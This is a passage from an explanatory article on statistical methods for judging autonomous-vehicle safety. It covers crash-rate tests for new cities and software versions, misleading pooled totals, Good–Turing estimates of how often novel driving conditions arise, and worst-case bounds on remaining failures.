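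The percentages appear too high to be guaranteed minimums. For the summer scenarios alone, the conservative formula from the previous section gives 82.7%. With the winter scenarios included, at least one prior that meets all the stated conditions gives only 84.7%. The paper omits its proof, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. The exchange rate is more plausible, since by direct calculation the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones. By the same calculation, 95% confidence would take about 1,730 summer scenarios without the winter evidence, so the old record reduces the number needed by less than a tenth.

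Adding a direct belief in B does reduce the mileage required in the earlier example of death rates. If the assessor is 90% confident that B also meets the goal, the requirement falls from 177 million miles to 81 million when φ is 80%, and from 19 million to 11 million when φ is 99%.

The seasonal argument assumes that the scenarios people class as adverse are the ones in which the car fails most. If low sun impairs its cameras more than rain does, summer could be worse despite having fewer adverse scenarios. The argument also can't be reversed, because a company that tested in summer would have little reason to believe that winter was no worse.

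The example doesn't cover software updates, which the three researchers plan to add. They also want to base φ on a separate measure of how well a set of test scenarios represents real operation, so that it depends less on judgement. They say the omitted proof is similar to those in a 2022 workshop paper and related ones. The workshop paper, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, deals with changes to the vehicle itself.

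### Detecting a worse rate in a new city

A fleet's crashes in a new city can show whether its old record still applies. Suppose a fleet that averages 0.68 injury crashes per million miles drives 5.4 million miles in a new city. If its crash rate hasn't changed, it will average 3.7 injury crashes over that distance. A test at the 5% level would conclude that the rate has risen if there were eight or more, since an unchanged rate would produce that many only 3.4% of the time. If the true rate has doubled, the fleet will average 7.3 crashes, and the test will detect the change only 45% of the time.

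That was roughly Atlanta's mileage when Waymo (2026) first included the city in its analysis, with data to March. By June, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, and the fleet average was 0.67 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Atlanta would be expected to have 5.8 crashes. The alarm threshold is 11 crashes, and the test would detect a doubled rate about 60% of the time.

Waymo had seven injury crashes in Atlanta. If its crash rate there matched the fleet average, it would have seven or more 36% of the time, so there is no sign of a problem. But the 95% upper bound on the Atlanta rate is 2.3 times the fleet average, so the rate could still have doubled. Even a doubled rate would be far below Waymo's estimate for human drivers, who would have had about 56 injury crashes over the same distance. The test checks whether the fleet's record carries over to Atlanta, not whether the cars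 are safer than people.

| Change to detect with 80% power | Miles needed after the change |
|---|---|
| Injury crash rate doubles | 14 million |
| Injury crash rate rises by 50% | 45 million |
| Rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries doubles | 840 million |

At its pace from April to June 2026, Waymo would reach 14 million miles in Atlanta in about five months. The whole fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week, so an update installed on every car would cover that distance in less than four weeks. If only a tenth of the cars had the update, it would take about 35 weeks. A gradual rollout limits the harm a bad release can do, but it also delays evidence about the release's safety.

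The more cities a company monitors, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. With ten cities, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is up to 40%. Checking every week instead of once at a planned mileage raises that chance further. The company should therefore set a stricter threshold for each test, which requires more miles.

### How pooled totals mislead

When a fleet has already driven many miles, a recent change in its crash rate has little effect on its overall rate. If Waymo's injury crash rate doubled after June 2026 and stayed that high for 14 million miles, the fleet would have about 19 injury crashes over that distance instead of nine. The published reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

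Pooling can also make software look better when it has become worse. In this invented example, a new version has a 20% higher crash rate than the old one on both city and suburban roads.

| | Old version, million miles | Old version, crashes | New version, million miles | New version, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80 | 80 | 20 | 24 |
| Suburbs | 20 | 5 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 100 | 48 |

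The overall rate falls by 44%, from 0.85 to 0.48 crashes per million miles, because most of the driving has moved to the suburbs. Applying the same mix of roads to both versions, as in the earlier comparison of Tesla's collision rates, corrects for this. With the old mix, the new version's rate would be 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.02, which is 20% higher than the old version's 0.85.

Waymo's mix of cities has shifted too. Phoenix accounted for 48% of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2025, according to figures in EVMagz, but 23% of those driven from April to June 2026. If every city had kept its latest published rate throughout, this shift alone would have raised the fleet's injury crash rate by 8%.

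Human crash rates vary much more between cities, so the shift would also have raised the human benchmark, from about 3.6 to 4.0 crashes per million miles. Waymo mostly corrects for this by recalculating its benchmark for the places where it drives, but a comparison with a fixed national rate would not.

Pooling cities is therefore more reasonable for estimating Waymo's injury rate than for estimating its advantage over human drivers. The differences in injury rate between cities could be due to chance, since differences at least as large would occur about 18% of the time if the true rate were the same everywhere. The advantage over human drivers varies more clearly between cities, in both Waymo's estimates and those of IIHS.

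A safety record is specific to the types of road driven as well as to the city. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars using the company's fifth-generation driving system failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and drove into freeway construction zones. The report lists six such events on two days. Waymo's injury comparison covers only surface streets, so its 92 million miles in Phoenix provide no evidence about that fault.

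### What to report and when to separate the records

A company should publish miles and crashes for each combination of software version, city and road type, along with the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles. Waymo publishes its miles by location but not by software version, so outsiders can't use the version field in federal crash reports to calculate a crash rate for each version.

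Outsiders can at least separate recent driving from older driving. Subtracting Waymo's figures to March 2026 from those to June gives the following injury crash rates per million miles.

| Area | Rate to March 2026 | Million miles, April–June | Crashes, April–June | Rate, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 11.6 | 6 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.70 | 15.3 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 15.3 | 11 | 0.72 |
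| Austin | 0.70 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.71 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 |

The rate fell in all five areas. To test whether chance could explain this, one can compare the new crashes' share of the total with the new miles' share:

expected new crashes = all crashes × new miles / all miles

The latest quarter has 18.7% of the miles, so at an unchanged rate it would have about 34 of the 183 crashes. The chance of 27 or fewer at that rate is about 10%. This is at most weak evidence that the rate fell, and the count may rise if people report injuries late or Waymo revises earlier entries.

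Small fixes shouldn't each start a new record, because then no record would be long enough to use. Zhao and colleagues allow for a new crash rate after a new software architecture, a thorough retraining of a machine-learning component or a move to another country. For a driverless fleet, it makes sense to add new sensors, a new type of vehicle, a new city and a new type of road to that list. The company should decide which changes qualify before it sees any crashes, since otherwise it could start a new record whenever the old one looked bad.

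A change in counting rules, such as the new federal reporting thresholds of June 2025, is also a reason to split the record. The new thresholds have less effect on counts of injury and airbag crashes, to which Waymo (2025) shifted the focus of its published comparisons that same month.

After a large change, the new record should be judged on its own until it is long enough to have an 80% chance of revealing a doubled injury rate. This takes as many miles as would have produced about 9.2 injury crashes at the old rate, which gives the 14 million miles in the table. If the number of crashes stays below the alarm threshold over that distance, it is reasonable to combine the records to estimate injury rates, as long as the company still publishes them separately too. If the number reaches the threshold, the old miles should no longer count towards claims about the new version or city.

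A regulator might want to detect a 50% increase rather than a doubling, but by either standard Atlanta's 8.6 million miles are still too few to justify merging its record with the rest. No new release or city will accumulate enough miles to run such a test on deaths soon enough to be useful. A claim that an update hasn't made the cars deadlier therefore has to rest on injury data and on the reasons, before deployment, to believe the update does no harm.

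## Estimating how often unseen conditions still arise

Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles in a new city before its injury crashes could reliably reveal a doubled crash rate. A log of everything the cars encounter grows much faster than a list of crashes, so it can show sooner whether the city contains situations new to the fleet. Analysts can also use the log to estimate how often the cars will meet new conditions, even without knowing what those conditions are.

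ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they make the system behave dangerously. A company that follows it has to judge whether the chance of meeting an unknown, hazardous scenario is small enough. But Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that the standard has no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. The novelty rate fills part of that gap by measuring how often unknown scenarios arise, though not how many of them are hazardous.

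### Sorting and counting

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write rules for sorting situations into types, before seeing any counts.
2. Sort every situation in the log by those rules.
3. Count how many types have one entry in the log, how many have two, and so on.
4. Calculate the novelty rate from these counts, and extrapolate it to further driving.

The rules for classifying events can draw on five layers that Birkemeyer and colleagues use to compare scenarios: the course and surface of the road, its signs and markings, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving road users, and weather. An analyst who uses only the layer for moving road users would classify a cyclist riding through a construction site in the rain as "cyclist". With all five layers, the same event might be the only one of its type.

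Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles and logs 200,000 situations, one every five miles. Most belong to common types with hundreds of entries each. The rare types are distributed like this:

| Entries in the log | Number of types |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |

The 40 types with a single entry are called singletons. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct types against miles driven. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, and its slope at any point is the rate at which new types appear.

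### The Good–Turing estimate

Pick one of the 200,000 entries at random and check whether its type appears anywhere else in the log. It doesn't if the entry is one of the 40 singletons, so the chance is 40 / 200,000, or 0.02%. If the order of the entries doesn't matter, the next situation the fleet meets is like an entry picked at random. Its chance of being new is therefore also about 0.02%:

chance that the next situation is new ≈ singletons / entries

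The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it for unseen species and linguists for unseen words.

The version per mile follows from the Poisson model. Suppose a type arises λ times per mile on average, and the fleet has driven t miles. The chance that the type is still missing from the log is exp(−λt), so on average it adds λ × exp(−λt) to the novelty rate. The chance that it has exactly one entry is λt × exp(−λt), which is t times as large. This holds for every type, however rare, so it also holds for the sum over all types:

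novelty rate ≈ singletons / miles

In the example, the novelty rate is 40 per million miles, or one novel condition every 25,000 miles.

The derivation assumes that each type of condition arises at a constant rate and that its occurrences are independent. It requires no assumption about how many types exist or how rare they are. Although the rate for each type is constant, the total rate at which new types appear can fall as the fleet drives.

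A log with no singletons gives an estimated novelty rate of zero, which is no more believable than a death rate of zero after a few miles without a death. As with deaths, the 95% upper bound on the expected novelty rate is then 3 divided by the miles driven.

### How accurate the estimate is

McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good–Turing Estimators*, proved a bound on the error that holds for any mixture of common and rare types. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated chance that the next situation is new differs from the true chance by no more than

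constant × √(ln(1/δ) / entries)

The bound shows that the estimate becomes accurate as the log grows, but it is too loose to be useful when novelty is rare. With 200,000 entries and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.39%. Even with a constant of 1, the possible error would be about 19 times the estimate of 0.02%.

The Poisson model gives a more practical figure:

standard error = √(singletons + 2 × types with two entries) / miles

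The first term under the square root comes from chance variation in the number of singletons. The second comes from chance variation in the novelty rate, because that rate depends on which types the fleet happened to miss. In the example, the standard error is √(40 + 30), or 8.4 novel conditions per million miles, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 24 to 56.

### Predicting new types in further driving

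Multiplying the novelty rate by the next million miles gives 40 new types, which is too many because the rate will fall along the way. Good and Toulmin corrected for this in 1956. Let r be the further miles divided by the miles already driven, and let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be the numbers of types with one, two, three or more entries. Then

expected new types = r × f₁ − r² × f₂ + r³ × f₃ − r⁴ × f₄ + …

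The formula comes from the same Poisson model. A type not seen in the first t miles has a chance of 1 − exp(−λrt) of appearing in the next rt miles. Expanding this as a power series in λrt, multiplying by exp(−λt) and summing over all types gives the alternating sum.

For another million miles, r is 1, and the expected number of new types is 40 − 15 + 8 − 5 + 3 = 31. The standard error is about 10, so anything from 11 to 51 would be unsurprising. The sum leaves out the common types because each would add or subtract 1 depending on whether its number of entries was odd or even, which is irrelevant to how many types are missing.

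The series breaks down when r is greater than 1, because each power of r is larger than the one before. For another 2 million miles, the terms are 80, −60, 64, −80 and 96, so the running total is 80, 20, 84, 4 and then 100. But even a constant novelty rate of 40 per million would produce only 80 new types over that distance. The later terms depend on counts of only a few types, and multiplying those counts by 16 or 32 magnifies their chance variation.

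Efron and Thisted (1976) faced this problem in *Estimating the Number of Unseen Species: How Many Words Did Shakespeare Know?*. They predicted that newly discovered works as long as all of Shakespeare's known ones would contain about 11,400 words he hadn't used before. To look further ahead, they gave less weight to the later terms. One version multiplies the k-th term by the chance of getting at least k heads in a fixed number of tosses of a biased coin, which lands heads with probability 1 / (1 + r). With five tosses, the example gives these predictions:

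| Further miles | New types at a constant 40 per million | Good–Toulmin series | With Efron and Thisted's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 million | 40 | 31 | 30 |
| 2 million | 80 | 100 | 47 |
| 3 million | 120 | 525 | 59 |

The weighted figures are plausible, but they depend somewhat on the number of tosses. Three tosses would give an estimate of 43 new types in the next 2 million miles instead of 47.

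In *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) proved that the largest value of r at which such methods are reliable grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of entries, and that no method can do better for every possible mixture of types. Recording ten times as many situations, 2 million instead of 200,000, would therefore raise the limit on r by only about 19%. Data from a pilot of 1 million miles can't support a forecast of how often new conditions will arise around the billionth mile.

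### Testing whether a list of types is complete

Researchers working with driving data have mostly asked whether their list of scenario types is complete, rather than how often new ones arise. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many picture cards someone must buy to complete a set. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type with frequency p to the known types, then simulate how many entries are needed to record every type at least once with a probability of 95% or 99%.

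If the undiscovered type is much rarer than the known ones, no simulation is necessary:

entries needed = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p), or about 3 / p at 95% confidence

This is the same formula as the one for event-free miles, with an unseen type in place of a death. For p = 0.001 it gives 2,994 entries, and the simulations gave 2,991 with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. Hauer and colleagues conclude that the number of known types doesn't seem to matter.

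Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They applied the test to drone recordings of German motorways, using software that groups three-second scenes of up to nine vehicles into a preset number of categories. The table shows the entries needed at 95% confidence in both studies.

| Study | Known types | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
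|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| Hauer and colleagues, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

The frequency of the rarest known type explains the disagreement. The simulated collector has to find every known type again, so one very rare type can determine how many entries are needed. The city example with 30 types includes 15 with frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so it needs 46,007 entries even when p is 0.001. Roßberg and colleagues built their categories from 9,841 scenes. If one of the 128 categories contained a single scene, finding it again with 95% probability would take about 29,500 entries, close to the 29,986 they report. Dividing conditions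 into more types tends to make the rarest type rarer, so the number of types matters indirectly.

(They ran 100,000 simulations, although their formula called for trillions, and describe the results as approximations. In fact 100,000 are enough to estimate such figures to within about 1%.)

Any log with a singleton therefore fails the coupon-collector test. A type with one entry among R has an estimated frequency of 1/R, and finding it again with 95% probability takes about 3R entries. The fleet with 40 singletons would fail at any value of p, but it could pass if its rare types were merged into common ones. Coarser categories have the same effect in the motorway recordings. At p = 0.001, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of what is needed with 128.

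Passing the test also supports a narrower claim than "all scenarios tested". In one of Hauer and colleagues' examples, the log has 50,000 entries, more than the 46,561 needed for p = 0.0001 at 99% confidence. They conclude that no undiscovered type has a frequency of 0.0001 or more. This limits the frequency of each missing type separately, but a company needs to know how often its cars will meet any of them. Because the log has no singletons, the Good–Turing method can bound their combined frequency directly. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next situation is new is 3 / 50,000, or 0.006%.

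Three of the four sets of frequencies in the 2019 study are invented, and one pair would be nearly impossible under the study's own assumptions. The list of motorway types grows from 15 after 1,000 entries to 45 after 50,000. But even the rarest of the 45 has a frequency of 0.003, which gives it a 95% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 entries, so the fleet would be very unlikely to miss 30 types. If a real log looked like this, it would probably be because the cars had moved to different roads.

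### Collecting enough data on known types

A log can contain every type of situation and still have too few examples of each. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) studied this using about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. They described each manoeuvre by its average deceleration, the speed lost and the final speed, then estimated how accurately the sample reproduced the true distribution of these three numbers.

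They needed about 800 manoeuvres to reach their example threshold of 0.003 on a measure of error if deceleration was independent of the two speeds, and about 28,000 if it wasn't. They considered independence a reasonable assumption because the correlation was fairly low, but assuming it reduced the number of manoeuvres needed by a factor of 35.

De Gelder and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold of about 0.001 for studying extreme cases. Extending their fitted curves that far gives about 54,000 manoeuvres with independence and 13 million without it, or roughly 1,200 and 270,000 hours of driving respectively at the rate in their sample. The larger figure is a long extrapolation from 2,800 data points, but it suggests that 60 hours is far too little to study extreme braking. They compare the search for entirely new kinds of scenario to the unseen species problem and leave it to later work.

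In a later study from the same group, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measured coverage instead. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from the same motorway recordings that Roßberg and colleagues used, and found that coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions. This means that the scenarios captured everything relevant in the recordings. They list as future research the question of whether the recordings captured everything on the road.

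City driving needs a different set of types. In *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues describe urban traffic as a set of manoeuvres and detect them in recordings of test drives. Counting the distinct manoeuvres, or combinations of them, as recordings accumulate would produce a discovery curve. The record is called saturated when further driving adds almost no new ones. Saturation applies only to what the types describe, so a record can contain every manoeuvre that vehicles make at a junction but no example of a flooded junction.

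None of these studies uses logs from a driverless fleet. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes but not how many types of situation its cars have met only once or twice, so outsiders can't calculate its novelty rate.

### Blind-spot mass

A type with only one or two entries may be almost as unfamiliar to a machine-learning system as one with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore measures the chance that the next situation belongs to a type with fewer than a chosen number of entries. When that number is one, this is the chance of a completely new type, estimated by dividing the number of types with exactly one entry by the total number of entries.

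Good's method also applies to types that already have entries. Types with exactly k entries will together arise about (k + 1) × f₍ₖ₊₁₎ times over a distance equal to the one already driven. In the fleet example, types with fewer than five entries should therefore arise 40 + 30 + 24 + 20 + 15 = 129 times per million miles, or about once every 7,750 miles. About 40 of those encounters would be with types that have no earlier entries.

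Pal and colleagues used data from body-worn motion sensors and from 275 hospital admissions, not from driving. They report that in both datasets about 95% of the probability lies in types with fewer than five entries. They take the similarity between the two as evidence that such blind spots are a general property of deployed machine learning.

The match is weak evidence for that. Although the paper presents a Good–Turing method, its results come from the observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to any type with no entries. The hospital figure therefore counts the admissions, 261 of 275, whose main diagnosis code appeared fewer than five times in the sample. It doesn't estimate how often a new diagnosis would arise. The sensor figure depends on how finely the researchers divided tilt and movement. They used an especially fine division for this comparison, and a coarser one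 would have given a lower percentage.

Their other sensor results show how much the choice of types matters. Sorting the same 1,533 five-second recordings from a public dataset by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of probability in thinly covered types rose each time.

### How the choice of types changes the rate

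An analyst can produce almost any novelty rate by changing the rules for sorting situations into types. The rules could put every situation in one type called "driving", so that nothing is ever new, or record the exact position of every vehicle, so that everything is new.

Splitting each type in the fleet example into two equally common variants, such as day and night, tends to increase the number of singletons. A type with two entries has a 50% chance of becoming two singletons, and types with more entries can also produce them.

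| Variants per type | Novel conditions per million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 89 |
| 10 | 111 |

Splitting every type in two has the same effect on the novelty rate as discarding half of the log. Under the finer rules, the fleet has a novelty rate of about 64 per million after 1 million miles, which is the rate it would have had after its first 500,000 miles under the original rules.

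Comparisons between companies are therefore meaningless unless the companies use the same rules for sorting conditions into types. A company that reports 10 new types per million miles may define types more broadly than one that reports 100, rather than have more experience. Changes over time within one fleet are more informative, provided the company applies its latest rules to the whole log. Otherwise, a software update that distinguishes more objects will look like a sudden increase in new conditions.

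The most useful rules separate situations that require different behaviour from the car. A ladder and a sofa in the road can share a type if the car should avoid both in the same way, but a plastic bag needs its own type because the car can safely drive over it. These judgements can introduce bias, so a company should settle the rules before counting and publish the rate under at least one coarser and one finer set. If two people who sort the same sample often disagree, the rules are too vague for the singleton count to mean much.

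### Novelty that nobody notices

A new condition is counted only if a person or software recognises that it doesn't fit an existing type. The method used by Roßberg and colleagues can't do this. It assigns every scene to the nearest of a fixed number of categories, so recording could continue for years without producing a new one. A horse on the motorway, for example, would be assigned to whichever category the surrounding traffic most resembled.

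An audit can show how serious the problem is. Suppose someone re-examines 2,000 randomly chosen entries from the fleet's common types and finds one that belongs to a type missing from the list. That suggests about 100 such entries among the full 200,000, although the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 560. If each of the 100 belonged to a different type, the true number of singletons would be 140 instead of 40, and the novelty rate would be 3.5 times the published rate.

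An audit of 2,000 entries that finds no errors isn't very reassuring either, because it leaves an upper bound of 300 misfiled entries, far more than the 40 singletons. To bring the bound down to 40, the auditor would have to check 15,000 entries without finding an error.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, propose a way to choose which entries to check. They model how often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, misses an object under known conditions, such as when the object is partly hidden. A statistical test then picks out scenes with more surprising results than the model accounts for. Experts review these scenes and either name a condition missing from the model, such as dense traffic, or attribute the results to chance. One scene discussed in the paper contains cars loaded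 on a trailer.

Checking only the surprising scenes takes much less work than a random audit, and it concentrates on conditions that impair the sensor. But it needs labels showing which objects were present, and a driverless fleet doesn't have those for most of its miles. Adee and colleagues had about 20,000 labelled examples, mostly from European motorways. The method also misses new conditions that the lidar handles well, so it can't replace a random audit for estimating how often new conditions arise overall.

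### New seasons, new cities and repeated events

The Good–Turing estimate applies to more driving of the same kind. A log from April to September has few entries for ice, and its singletons don't show how many icy situations the fleet will meet in January. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains.

Once a fleet has driven a little in a new place, the estimate can be calculated for that place alone:

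novelty rate in a city ≈ singletons that occurred in that city / miles driven there

The types counted for a city must be singletons in the whole log, not just in that city's part of it. Suppose the example fleet drove 900,000 miles in its original city, with 25 singletons, and 100,000 miles in a new city, with the other 15. The novelty rate is about 28 per million miles in the original city and 150 in the new one. The pooled rate of 40 is far too low for a company that plans to do most of its driving in the new city. The same formula works for seasons, night driving and types of road.

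The estimate also assumes that the log contains situations in the same proportions as real traffic. Companies often keep only the recordings they find interesting, which inflates the share of unusual types. Roßberg and colleagues chose similar numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes in which the car kept its lane. Balancing the data helps train the software, but motorway drivers stay in their lanes most of the time, so the frequencies in the data don't match those on the road.

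Repeated entries from a single event have the opposite effect and make new conditions look rarer than they are. For example, Waymo's six drives into freeway construction zones in Phoenix all happened on two days. A log that counts each car separately has six entries for this condition, so the condition isn't a singleton and adds nothing to the estimated novelty rate. If half of the fleet's new conditions arrive in such clusters, the estimate will be about half the true rate. Counting all entries from the same cause on the same day as one occasion removes most of this error.

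### Reading the discovery curve

Each of these problems affects the discovery curve differently.

| Problem | Sign in the discovery curve |
|---|---|
| Finer types | The whole curve is higher and flattens later |
| Unnoticed novelty | The curve flattens early, then jumps when someone re-sorts old entries |
| Seasons | The curve steepens at the same time each year, less so after the first |
| A new city | The curve bends upwards on the date the fleet arrives |
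| Repeated entries | New types keep appearing faster than singletons / miles predicts |

A bend can also be due to chance, but a simple test can help tell the difference. If nothing has changed, each entry is equally likely to fall in the first or second half of the miles. A type with k entries then has a chance of (1/2)^k of appearing only in the second half. For the 71 rare types in the example, the expected number that first appear in the second half is

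40/2 + 15/4 + 8/8 + 5/16 + 3/32 = 25

Chance alone would usually keep the number of rare types that first appeared in the second half between 18 and 32. If the number is 45, the company should look for a new season, a new area or a change in the sorting rules, and estimate the novelty rate from driving after the change. If it is only 10, the cars may have settled into a narrower set of routes, or the people sorting the log may have stopped looking carefully for new types. The test can't detect new conditions that went unnoticed throughout, so a company needs a random audit even when its discovery curve looks normal.

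## How much risk the unseen conditions carry

A fleet that meets 40 new conditions per million miles could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how its cars respond to them. Many new conditions do no harm. A car that has never met a parade float may simply follow it slowly. The risk that unseen conditions add is

harm per mile = novelty rate × probability that a novel condition leads to harm

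Harm here can mean a crash, an injury or a death. If 1 in 10,000 new conditions leads to a death, the fleet will have 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles from new conditions alone. At 1 in 1,000, it will have 4, more than three times the rate for human driving from all causes.

### Why the probability of harm is harder to estimate

A log with 40 singletons, or conditions recorded only once, is enough to estimate how often new conditions arise to within about 40%. Directly estimating the probability of harm requires records of new conditions that led to harm, and the log may not contain any.

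If a fleet meets 40 new conditions per million miles, no more than about 1 in 3,670 of them can be fatal if deaths from new conditions are to stay below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for event-free miles, showing that the fatal share is this low at 95% confidence takes about 11,000 new conditions without a death. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to meet that many, which matches Kalra and Paddock's figure because the novelty rate cancels out of the calculation. In practice the drive would be longer, because the novelty rate falls as the fleet logs more miles.

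Splitting the risk into two factors therefore doesn't reduce the miles needed unless the company has other evidence about the probability of harm. The company could remove some known types of condition from the software's training data and test in simulation how the car handles them. That would provide useful evidence only about conditions that engineers already know how to simulate.

The conditions a fleet has already met are a biased sample of those it could meet. Common conditions tend to appear first, so the ones still unseen are rarer on average, and engineers are less likely to have prepared for them. A car that handled its first thousand new conditions well may therefore do worse on the next thousand.

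A few very dangerous types of condition can also account for most of the risk, which an average probability doesn't show. Suppose 38 of the 40 new conditions per million miles each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and the other two, one of them a flooded underpass, each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Those two account for 98% of the expected deaths. If the fleet moves to a city where four of the 40 are that dangerous, its risk from new conditions nearly doubles even though its novelty rate stays the same.

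### Ten common hazards or ten thousand rare ones

Engineers fix hazards as the fleet finds them, but how much this helps depends on how common each hazard is. Suppose two fleets each meet 10 dangerous situations per million miles. Fleet A faces 10 common hazards, each arising once per million miles. Fleet B faces 10,000 rare hazards, each arising once per billion miles. Both companies fix every hazard perfectly the first time it appears.

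| Miles driven | A: hazards fixed | A: remaining rate per million miles | B: hazards fixed | B: remaining rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 million | 6 | 3.7 | 10 | 9.99 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.0005 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 100 million | 10 | 0 | 952 | 9.0 |
| 271.3 million | 10 | 0 | 2,376 | 7.6 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0 | 6,321 | 3.7 |

Fleet A is almost free of hazards after 10 million miles. Over the same distance, fleet B's engineers fix ten times as many hazards but lower the rate by only 1%. Even after nearly 2,400 fixes at Waymo's current mileage, three-quarters of fleet B's original risk would remain.

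Fleet B has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare types of event together make up a substantial share of what happens. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn that driving may have a heavy tail too. They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data. An event that happens once every 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. If there are 1,000 such events, about 368 will be missing, and the fleet will meet one of the missing events roughly every 270,000 miles.

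Koopman and Wagner argue that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost more than any company can afford. A developer who judges the car safe based on all the evidence about known hazards could still be wrong.

They don't measure how heavy the tail is. A company could get some idea from how often hazards repeat in its log. If neither fleet fixed anything, fleet A's first 10 dangerous situations would typically involve six or seven different hazards, while fleet B's would almost certainly involve 10. A company that does fix hazards could check whether the rate of new ones is falling. Over the first million miles, that rate would fall by 63% in fleet A and hardly change in fleet B.

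### Adams's data on rare software faults

The best-known evidence about rare faults comes from ordinary software. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), by the IBM researcher Adams, studied how often customers ran into faults in the company's products. Many of the faults would each appear only once in thousands of years of use. IBM could still observe them because so many customers ran the same software. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use will appear about twice a year across 10,000 computers.

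People often rightly cite this result to show that testing can't find everything. Adams also found that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from removing a fairly small number of frequent ones, which users discovered early. IBM's products had many rare faults, but together these caused a minor share of the trouble, so in that respect the products were closer to fleet A than to fleet B.

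Adams concluded that once software had been in use long enough, a typical customer should usually wait for a fault to cause a problem before installing the fix, because fixes can introduce new faults. A driverless-car company can't follow that advice for hazards that might kill someone the first time they appear. Its rare hazards may also matter more than IBM's rare faults did, because many come from the variety of events on roads, which engineers can't control.

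### A worst-case bound on the remaining failures

The remaining failure rate has an upper limit even if nobody knows how rare the remaining faults are. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived it for software that starts with N faults, each of which the developer fixes as soon as it causes a failure. For a car, a fault can be any type of condition that the software handles wrongly. The derivation has four steps:

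1. A fault that causes λ failures per mile has a probability of exp(−λT) of staying hidden for T miles.
2. It can cause later failures only if it has stayed hidden, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T miles is λ × exp(−λT).
3. This contribution is small if λ is high, because the fleet has probably found the fault already, and small if λ is low, because the fault hardly ever matters. It is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT).
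4. Adding up the largest possible contribution from each of the N faults gives the bound.

expected failure rate ≤ N / (e × T)

With 1,000 faults and Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1,000 / (2.718 × 271.3), or about 1.4 failures per million miles. The calculation uses only the number of faults and the distance, with no failure data.

The true rate equals the bound only if every fault has a failure rate of exactly 1/T. This is the case for Fleet B at 1 billion miles, where both are 3.7 per million miles. In real software, some faults are far more common than others, so the bound is pessimistic. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over five powers of ten, the actual rate could be about 4.2 times lower than the bound. For the 1,000 faults, that would be 0.3 failures per million miles.

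They later developed a less pessimistic version in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. This version relies on earlier research suggesting that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

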